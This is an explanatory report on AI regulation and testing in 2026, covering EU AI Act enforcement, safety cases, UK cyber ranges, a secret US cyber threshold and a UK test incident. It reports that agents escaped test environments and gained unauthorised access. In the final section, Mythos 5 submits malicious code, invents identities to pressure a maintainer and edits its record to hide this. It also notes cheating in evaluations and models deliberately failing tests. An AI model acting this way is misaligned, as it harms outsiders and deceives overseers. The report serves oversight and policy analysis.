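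For each risk, the framework must set out measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the current model has not reached. Northgate might place a model in its lowest tier for cyberattacks if it raises novices' success rate by less than 5 percentage points, in the middle tier between 5 and 25 points, and in the top tier above 25. It promises to release a middle-tier model only with a filter that withstands 40 hours of attack by experts, and not to release a top-tier model at all. The Code supplies none of these numbers, so Northgate chooses them and has to justify them to the Office.

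Northgate then evaluates Heron. It must use methods good enough to bring out the model's full ability, and it must usually engage qualified outside evaluators as well. Under the Code, it can go without outside evaluators if Heron is similar to a model that has already proved safe, or if Northgate searched early and found nobody suitable. In the hospital trial, Heron's uplift was 20 points, with a confidence interval of about 2 to 38. Experts need 50 hours to get past the new filter.

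Northgate then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty. Under the Code, it may go ahead only if it concludes that the risk is acceptable. It explains this conclusion in a Model Report, which also describes the model, the evaluations and the safeguards, and states the conditions under which the conclusion would no longer hold. The Office normally receives the report by the day of the release. Northgate doesn't have to wait for approval, because the EU doesn't license models in advance.

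After the release, Northgate must monitor how people use Heron. If it has reason to think the report's conclusion no longer holds, it must update the report. It must also report serious incidents. Once Northgate learns that Heron was involved in one, it has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm, such as lasting damage to someone's health.

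### Where the legal judgement begins

The Office can check factual questions about Heron, such as whether Northgate ran the trial properly, whether 50 hours is the right figure for the filter, and whether the report arrived on time. If it doubts the results, it can run its own tests of the model under Article 92. Up to this point, its work is much like a safety institute's, except that Northgate can't refuse.

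Northgate says that Heron's estimated uplift of 20 points puts it in the middle tier, where the filter makes it acceptable. An official at the Office points out that the interval extends to 38 points, so the true uplift could put Heron in the top tier, where Northgate has promised not to release it. Both have read the data correctly. The Code requires a safety margin, so some of the uncertainty must count against Northgate, but it doesn't specify how much. Testing also can't show that 25 points is the right boundary between the tiers.

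Northgate therefore has to judge first what the law requires, and the Commission can overrule it, for example by finding that Northgate has not done enough to "mitigate" the risk under Article 55. The Commission has published guidelines on the Act, but its *General FAQ* says that they are not legally binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Judges could end up reviewing a decision about acceptable risk that depends on an uplift trial with 80 participants.

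### Safety cases

Reaching a verdict from a test result requires an argument. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and aviation write this argument down as a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a developer's step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that the risks of its system are acceptable in the setting where people will use it. Regulators traditionally told companies how to design their products. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics complained that this gave companies little reason to look for dangers that the design rules had missed. With a safety case, the company has to start from the assumption that its system is unsafe and show otherwise.

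A safety case has four parts, which Buhl and colleagues illustrate with an imaginary AI model. The *objective* sets the tolerable level of risk, in their example less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The *argument* breaks this down into smaller claims, such as that the model lacks each of the abilities it would need to cause such an event. The *evidence* includes evaluations, reports by red-teamers and expert opinion. The *scope* defines when the case is valid. Their example allows for a year of improvements to the software and prompts around the model, and for some further training. Beyond those limits, the developer has to write a new case.

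No experiment could confirm that objective directly. Being 95 per cent confident that an event happens less than once in ten million years would take about 30 million years of observed operation without one. The developer instead has to infer that the objective is met from things it can measure, and the safety case sets out each step of that reasoning for a reviewer, including the weak ones.

The trial suggests that Heron has at least one dangerous ability, so Northgate would have to argue that its safeguards are strong enough. It might claim that few criminals have the skill to defeat the filter, that it would notice and close any jailbreak within a day, and that hospitals could recover from the few attacks that remained. The 50-hour result supports only the first claim, and only partly, since a skilled attacker might publish the jailbreak for others to use. An official could accept the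 measurement and still reject Northgate's case for that reason. Such a specific objection is more useful to Northgate than a general finding that its safeguards are inadequate, because it shows Northgate what to fix.

The Model Report already serves part of this purpose, since the company must use it to justify releasing the model and to specify when that justification would lapse. But a company could fill the report with test results and give little reasoning to connect them. Buhl and colleagues also distinguish a safety case from proof that a company has followed its own framework. In a safety case, Northgate would have to explain why a model below 25 points of uplift is safe enough, as well as show that Heron is below 25 points.

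Critics of safety cases in other industries say these documents give false assurance because good ones are very hard to write or review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. They add that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of much more capable systems, and that developers and regulators still need to build the capacity to review safety cases. A reviewer who lacks time or knowledge can miss a bad assumption in a persuasive document, so whether safety cases would help the Office depends largely on its staff.

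### What the Office has done so far

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. During that year the Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers about how they assess and reduce risks. The Commission still describes these dialogues as its first choice, with formal powers to follow when they are not enough.

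The Office soon took its first formal step, sending requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, had found the Office very cooperative until then and saw the requests as a sign that it now expected companies to be ready. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, according to Borak's (2026) *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

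Two incidents that summer made the matter more urgent. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face, and a recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). On 11 September a Commission spokesman told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. It was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

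In October, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that the Office had sent requests covering security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says that the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned the summer's incidents. The Office sent them because it had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, whereas an institute that relied on voluntary cooperation could have done little except ask again.

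Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market, so a developer could argue that an accident with an unreleased model falls outside the law. But Article 55 requires providers to address systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its release and use. If the Act doesn't cover unreleased models, the Office will have little authority over a growing source of danger, because companies run powerful agents internally long before releasing them to customers.

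By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced a fine, a compulsory evaluation or a recall under these powers. Four months is a short time for a regulator, so this is weak evidence about whether it will use them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Office briefed an advisory forum on its enforcement work on 16 November, and that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement.

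### Staff and outside experts

The Office is small for its workload. Earlier in 2026, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that it had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that a member of parliament had asked about the staffing after the revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model. By August, the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance together employed 71 people and expected about 40 more posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The two units have more than 30 companies to question, so they have at most about two people per company. The UK institute, which has no law to enforce, has more than a hundred technical experts.

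The Commission fills part of the gap with outsiders. The Scientific Panel's 60 experts can request information through the Commission and raise alerts about risky models. The Commission also announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, would advise the Office on testing and evaluation. The EU's cybersecurity agency helps too, and Anthropic has offered the agency access to Mythos. The Office hires contractors for some of the technical work. The Commission says a recent call for tenders on AI safety included a contract for evaluating the safety and security of AI agents.

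The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate models under Article 92. It must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. These checks protect the credibility of the result, but they could rule out some of the best candidates, because people who can test advanced models often learned how by working for the companies that make them. A similar problem arises with the outside evaluators whom developers engage under the Code. The Commission has asked experts to help it set requirements for these evaluators' qualifications and independence.

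### Broad principles, detailed rules and voluntary tests

The Act's critics can fairly ask whether a law can keep up with the science. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) analyse this as a choice between broad principles, such as a duty to make systems safe, and specific rules, such as a duty to follow a particular test protocol. Rules are easier and cheaper to enforce than principles and make it clearer to companies what they have to do, but they go out of date more easily and encourage box-ticking.

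Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, supervising closely how developers apply them, and adding rules as the science matures. The EU has roughly done this. Article 55 refers to the "state of the art", so what counts as an adequate evaluation can change without a new law. The Code is more specific, and a formal standard may later go further. The compute threshold and the incident deadlines are already plain rules. The threshold is more likely to become outdated than the deadlines, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute, while a two-day incident deadline doesn't depend on how a model works.

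This approach relies on Schuett and colleagues' assumption that regulators have limited expertise but are better placed to judge a company's practices than to write detailed rules for them. The assumption is plausible, since it is usually easier to find a flaw in a plan than to write a plan, but it may not hold. Judging whether Northgate's tiers are sensible still takes people who understand uplift trials, and Northgate can probably afford more of them than the Office can. Without enough experts, the Office might accept whatever tiers the companies propose, and a principle would then require less of companies than a simple rule would. Schuett and colleagues therefore call for regulators to build their capacity urgently.

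The voluntary institutes have a better record of getting problems fixed. In 2025 OpenAI repaired two flaws within one business day of hearing about them from American testers, while the Commission has yet to show publicly that any of its requests made a model safer. A developer may also speak more freely to testers who can't fine it. But the voluntary system has no good way to respond when a company withholds information. By October 2026 the Office had faced this problem with two of the world's leading developers, and it could set a deadline and threaten a fine.

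The Act is therefore easiest to defend where it relies least on uncertain science. An official doesn't need a mature theory of uplift to establish that a company failed to report an incident, refused access to a model or ran no evaluation. A recall based on a disputed estimate is much harder to defend, and the Commission would be wise to reserve recalls for cases where the evidence is clear or the possible harm is very large. The power to order a recall may matter even if the Commission never uses it, because a developer that knows a recall is possible has more reason to agree to changes in a dialogue with the Commission. Under Article 93, the Commission can then make those commitments binding.

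### South Korea's institute in statute

South Korea has also put its approach into law, but with much weaker sanctions. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 12 gives the country's AI safety institute a statutory basis, which the British and American institutes lack. Developers must assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life if they trained it with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold the government sets by decree. This is ten times the EU's threshold, so it covers fewer models.

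The institute researches and evaluates risks, while the science ministry investigates violations and orders corrections. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly €18,000), about a thousandth of the EU's €15 million. It would cost a large developer less than a single serious evaluation, and the government promised companies a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. The statute also does not guarantee the institute's future, since it provides only that the minister "may" operate one.

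## Cyber tests and the classified US threshold of 2026

The EU and South Korea publish the amount of training compute that brings a model under their strictest rules. In June 2026 the United States chose a different trigger, a model's ability to hack, and kept the test and the threshold secret. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes results from its own cyber tests, which are the best public guide to what a secret test could measure and how meaningful its threshold would be.

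### Isolated exercises and simulated networks

UK AISI has tracked models' hacking abilities since 2023. Its testers first questioned chatbots, then moved to capture-the-flag challenges like those in the 2024 tests. Each challenge tests a few skills on a self-contained system, so it is easy to repeat and score. Real intruders have to link dozens of steps across several machines, which can take human experts days or weeks.

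To measure that ability, the institute builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring the network to taking it over. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Another, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In both, the attacker starts with access to the network.

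Completing a range is much harder than completing any one of its steps. If all 32 steps were equally difficult and a model had a 96.3 per cent chance of completing each, it would finish the whole attack about 30 per cent of the time (0.963^32 ≈ 0.30). With a 98.4 per cent chance at each step, it would finish about 60 per cent of the time. A small gain in reliability at each step can double the completion rate, which helps explain why results on ranges can jump from one model to the next.

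### Results for the Mythos models

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It considered the model so dangerous that it started an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*

UK AISI published its own findings that month in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. In late 2024, the best model passed fewer than half of the much easier apprentice challenges, even though one success in ten attempts counted as a pass. The 2026 figure is an average over repeated attempts, which is a stricter measure.

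In May the institute added results for GPT-5.5 and for a newer version of Mythos Preview in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Model | "The Last Ones" (32 steps) | "Cooling Tower" (7 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 steps on average | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, April results | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts; 22 steps on average | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Completed in 6 of 10 attempts | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |
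| GPT-5.5 | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |

The rise from three completions to six could be due to chance. Two equally capable models, given ten attempts each, would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time, and three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 per cent. The evidence is much clearer that the Mythos models could do something no earlier model had done.

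Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, and Epoch AI described its improvement on cyber benchmarks as modest. UK AISI later tested it on three new ranges with stronger defences, and Mythos 5 did not complete the hardest, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two models, OpenAI's newest, solved another difficult range, "Zero Energy", in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted way in.

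### What the scores leave open

The April test conditions favoured the attacker. Testers told Mythos Preview to attack and gave it access to the network. Nobody defended the network, and the tests did not penalise the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. UK AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed on "Cooling Tower" because it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the range, so the result is weak evidence of how skilled it is with industrial equipment.

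Scores also depend on how long a model may work, which testers limit by capping the number of tokens it can process. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the ranges, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. A threshold would therefore have to specify the token cap, or testers could push a model over the threshold by letting it work longer.

For comparisons over time, the institute uses a much smaller budget of 2.5 million tokens and calculates a "time horizon". This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 16 minutes. If the horizon starts at *L* and doubles every *d* months, its length after *t* months is

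*L* × 2^(*t*/*d*)

In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, which would multiply it by 2.8 in a year. By February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months, which would multiply the horizon by 5.9. A government using the older estimate to plan a year ahead would have expected a horizon about half as long as the newer estimate implies.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but AISI could not measure their horizons precisely because the test had become too easy. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, rated at eight to twelve hours, on every attempt. The task lengths are also uncertain, since human experts timed only a little over a third of the tasks and the institute estimated the rest.

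A raw count of successes may also overstate a model's skill, because UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A high score also does not predict how much damage a model will do after release. According to Epoch AI, sceptics point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet no catastrophe followed its launch. That is only modest reassurance, because the institute's tests measure what a model can do, and actual harm also depends on who uses it, which safeguards they face and how well their targets defend themselves.

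### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to create a classified test and a voluntary procedure for using it.

The order assigns this work to the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security. The Department of War acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive systems. Homeland Security acts through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The order requires them to consult others, including NIST, the parent body of the American testing centre.

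Together they had to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring advanced cyber capabilities and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials.

Under the voluntary procedure, a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", and help the government choose those partners. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The partners are meant to use their early access to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order also asks CISA to help operators such as rural hospitals, community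 banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Defenders could then find and fix weaknesses before attackers had an equally capable tool.

The order says nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* contrasts this cooperation with the Biden administration's regulation, which it calls "top-down".

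The order tells officials to maintain the test as well as develop it, so they can presumably adjust the threshold as models improve, as Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) points out. The threshold also measures danger more directly than the EU's compute threshold, which can miss a small but capable model. But an American developer cannot look up the threshold or see when it changes, whereas a European developer can calculate its training compute before it starts training.

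### Heron and the secret threshold

Suppose Northgate, the invented developer, wants to release a new version of its model Heron in the United States. Heron does well on public hacking challenges, so the company asks the government whether the model is covered. The order sets no deadline for an answer. In this example, the NSA takes three weeks, and its director decides that Heron is covered.

Northgate may learn little more than that. Officials share assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so the company might not find out whether Heron barely reached the threshold or far exceeded it. It cannot check how many attempts or tokens the testers allowed, or whether they gave a competitor's model the same budget. If the threshold were success in half of all attempts at "The Last Ones", the Mythos Preview in the April results would have been below it and the newer version above it, although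 chance could explain the difference. A developer that knew its models had such results would have good reason to ask for more attempts.

Northgate then hands over the model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites people briefed on the rules that officials completed in August. Under those rules, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and keep detailed logs of who did. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. This should reduce the mismatch that limited the o1 test in 2024, but it leaves less time to fix what the testers find.

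The 30 days end with the release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. If the partners get Heron two weeks before everyone else, the public launch will come 65 days after Northgate's first question: 21 for the decision, 30 for government access and 14 for the partners. Northgate helps choose the partners, but the order sets no criteria for who qualifies.

The order gives Northgate no way to appeal if it thinks the NSA has made a mistake, and under its final section it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. Wilson Sonsini concludes that participating developers have limited ability to challenge a designation because the record is classified and the standard is undefined. By contrast, a developer facing an EU fine can reply to the Commission's preliminary findings and later go to court. Northgate's main protection is that it can decline to enter the American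 procedure or leave it later.

Leaving may be harder than the order suggests. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary arrangements tend to become expected practice once most competitors have joined, and that companies that stay out may face informal pressure. The government has stronger tools outside the order. The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act to require information from developers, and Wilson Sonsini considers a covered model a strong candidate for export controls. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Trump administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Companies may therefore feel nearly obliged to accept an invitation from the NSA.

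If Northgate planned to publish Heron's weights, the review would probably not apply. According to Axios, the framework covers only closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. Excluding open models leaves a large gap because the best of them are only months behind closed models on cyber tasks. The review can therefore give defenders a head start, but it cannot keep an ability out of criminals' hands for long.

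### The reported halt to publication

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, *The Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported a dispute inside the White House about who should review powerful models and how much the public should see. Officials had told the American testing centre, then called CAISI, to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order, according to Gizmodo's summary of the *Journal* report, *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

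Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected on 26 June in a letter to the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. He defended the centre's work on Chinese models and argued that open findings help later researchers and that the centre had become a trusted resource for American developers. He also praised the NSA's expertise and asked the White House to let it work with the centre. Budd wanted the centre to publish "to the extent possible", which would allow some secret tests.

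The centre released assessments of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 (jointly with UK AISI) and GLM-5.3 between July and September, and draft guidance on uplift trials in November. These publications rule out a complete and lasting halt, although ABC News reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. They also don't fit a pause that lasted until officials completed the order's framework, because the GLM-5.2 assessment appeared two weeks before the framework was complete.

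The reports and the publications are easiest to reconcile if the restriction applied mainly to reviews of American companies' models. All three assessments concerned Chinese models, and the guidance is about methods. American models appeared only for comparison, in the GLM-5.2 assessment. If so, the public can still learn from the centre how an American model compares with a Chinese one, but not what the centre found when an American company gave it an unreleased model. Americans had to rely on the British institute for that kind of report on Mythos.

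### A framework the public cannot read

A White House official told reporters that the voluntary framework was completed by the 1 August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). On 4 August White House staff went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the government did not plan to publish the framework and that only participating companies would learn the details.

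OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already helped shape it by reviewing a draft and sending joint comments, according to a *Politico* report cited in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked that the government not interfere with A/B tests, which compare versions of a product, during development, and the White House agreed. Consulting the companies whose models the government will test is sensible, since the order requires officials to design the framework with developers. But smaller competitors, customers and independent researchers could not see the text, so they had no similar chance to comment on it.

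The order classifies the test and its threshold, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out that it does not say the framework must be secret. On 7 August the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. It also asked which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government had. On 1 September it sued the Commerce and Treasury departments and the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and science policy. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or the public. The complaint calls the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask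 Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported that the government first responded with 132 pages of records, almost entirely redacted. In mid-September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework, the documents identifying trusted partners, the legal authority, and the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, the government's clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director said it would withhold all 30 records it had found. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes the index of those records.

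| Withheld records | Date | Pages | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework for covered models | 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, and protection of internal deliberations and legal advice |
| Draft executive order, including discussion of legal authority | 24 May 2026 | 7 | Protection of internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | National security, a cybersecurity law and confidential business information |

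The earliest message in the index about partners cleared to use a covered model is dated 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework. The government was apparently already applying the order's main category while officials were still writing the rules. According to the index, the names of trusted partners came from confidential customer lists submitted to the government, which suggests that a developer's existing customers had an advantage.

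The letter says that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". The exemption it cites protects only properly classified information, yet The Next Web reported in August that the framework was not classified. A judge may therefore have to ask when officials classified it and whether they had good reason to. The framework remains secret, its legal basis has not been explained, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds by 6 November.

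### How much needs to be secret

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test questions. If a developer can see them, it can train its model on them, and the score no longer measures how well the model handles new problems. UK AISI wrote most of its 2024 challenges privately for that reason. Under the American order, a developer that wants to avoid review could instead train its model to fail the known tasks while keeping the underlying skill. Publishing a test based on the NSA's own knowledge could also show attackers which weaknesses the government worries about most.

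Test scores are less sensitive than test questions. A published ranking might help criminals choose a model, but they can also try the released models themselves. UK AISI published the success rates for Mythos Preview without giving anyone a usable method of attack, and organisations could use the findings to prepare. When the "Zero Energy" results were reported in December 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published advice in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The case for secrecy is stronger before a release, when a high score could make the model a target for theft.

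It is harder to decide whether the threshold should be secret. A company that knew the threshold could stop just short of it, or hold back some of a model's ability during the test. But if the threshold is secret, companies can't plan launches, and outsiders can't judge whether it is too strict or too lax. The government could compromise by publishing the kind of ability that triggers review, such as completing an attack on a defended network without human help, while keeping the test tasks and exact score secret.

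Secrecy is hardest to justify for the framework's procedural rules. Participating companies already know them, and a foreign government would gain little from learning how a developer may respond to a decision or how long the NSA may take to make one. A list of trusted partners is more sensitive because it would show thieves who has early access to a powerful hacking tool, which is a reason to withhold the names but not the criteria for choosing them.

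Outside checks matter because testers make mistakes that they may not notice. In the 2024 exercise with Llama, three institutes found the errors behind their different mathematics scores only after sharing code and reading the records together. Readers of UK AISI's published reports can see that a network had no defenders or that a test had become too easy. The NSA's experts may be just as careful, but nobody outside government can confirm it. If they set the token budget too low, a dangerous model could pass as harmless, and the public might learn of the error only after an attack.

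Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to detect. Early access to a leading model is commercially valuable, and the government helps decide who gets it. The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank usually sceptical of regulation, criticised the "black-boxed" evaluation framework because outsiders could not see the criteria or the reasoning behind an outcome. In September, signatories of an open letter also argued that the government has a responsibility to share how it reviews models, according to The Next Web. These criticisms don't prove that officials have favoured anyone, but officials would find it difficult to show that they hadn't, and that should concern companies with early access as well as those without it.

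### Separating the examiner from the judge

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a research and policy organisation, proposed a way to check the test without making it public. Its memo, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside experts could catch an error. The NSA might delay a harmless model at the developer's expense, or let a dangerous one through without safeguards.

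The objection is slightly overstated, because the order also gives the Treasury and Homeland Security a role in designing the test. But the NSA probably has the most relevant expertise of the three, and its director alone makes the final decision and is only required to consult others. Companies may also be less willing to volunteer if they can't tell whether the NSA treats them consistently.

The memo proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, run the tests. They already have secure facilities and staff who do classified work. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. The full text, which appears in Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, describes the procedure:

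1. The agencies named in the order write the secret benchmarks.
2. A developer volunteers a model, and the Department of Defense assigns it to a research centre.
3. The centre tests the model in an isolated environment and keeps the full logs and code.
4. It reports whether the model exceeds the threshold, does not exceed it, or leaves the answer undetermined.
5. The director of the NSA makes the final decision with this report as evidence.

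The government already divides the work this way when it buys cloud computing. Independent assessors check a provider's security, and a federal official decides whether to accept the risk. The memo suggests budgeting roughly $30–75 million for the first year and $20–50 million a year after that.

The third possible verdict, "undetermined", would be an improvement because it would often be the accurate one after a test of ten attempts. The NSA would then have to decide openly within government whether to test further or act on weak evidence. Keeping the logs would also let another cleared team check for cheating or an unsuitable token budget.

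But the centres would be more independent of AI companies than of the government. Agencies implementing the order sponsor all four centres that the memo names, and a centre that depends on the Department of Defense for its budget may hesitate to contradict the NSA, which is part of the same department. The centres also would not settle whether the threshold is in the right place, because they would apply benchmarks written by others. A cleared reviewer who reported to Congress could examine the choice of threshold without revealing the test questions to attackers.

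The memo's other, simpler proposal is that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does, after inviting public comment. The memo cites CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, founded in 2021, which never published clear criteria for membership. Its first members were mostly large cloud and security companies, and CISA's advisers later urged it to explain how others could join. Choosing who gets a powerful model early can have the effect of "picking winners and losers", which the White House says the administration is not in the business of doing. With published criteria, a rural hospital could at least find out whether it qualifies and apply.

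## The British test that reached a real software project, July 2026

The Federation of American Scientists' memo proposes that research centres test models in an isolated environment. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) deliberately gave models internet access in its July 2026 cyber tests. One model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, used that access to attack a real open-source software project, whose code anyone could read and propose changes to. UK AISI and Anthropic both investigated, and published their findings on 23 October.

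### What happened during the test

UK AISI ran the test to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. According to its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, the test consisted of 122 runs with seven models, including 43 with Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In each run, an agent had to solve a challenge such as finding a protected piece of data.

The institute had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, as testers usually do when they measure ability. It allowed internet access because a human attacker would have it and because the agents needed to download tools. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. A sandbox separated the agents from the institute's other systems, and none tried to break out.

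Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine runs (about 21 per cent of its runs), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one run (about 3 per cent). The runs were not independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often either model would take such actions on its own.

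In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to the project and created several fake identities to press the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent real people messages and files, some of them malicious. The maintainer rejected the code. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects outside the test.

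The institute's security team noticed the behaviour on the morning of 28 July, when its general monitoring showed data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. But it had begun three days earlier, and the institute had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. UK AISI admits that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

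The institute also said that the models it tested are not commercially available in that configuration. However, iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* pointed out that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to invited organisations for defensive work, without the safety classifiers built into its public model, Fable 5.

### Replaying the attack

During the test, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, better evidence that they were real should have stopped the attack. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at the institute tested this by replaying the incident.

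A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so on long tasks the software running it periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona". They then inserted up to 16 clarifications, in which they suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. They let the model continue from this edited summary for up to 50 turns. Another AI model simulated the websites and tools, so nothing reached the real internet.

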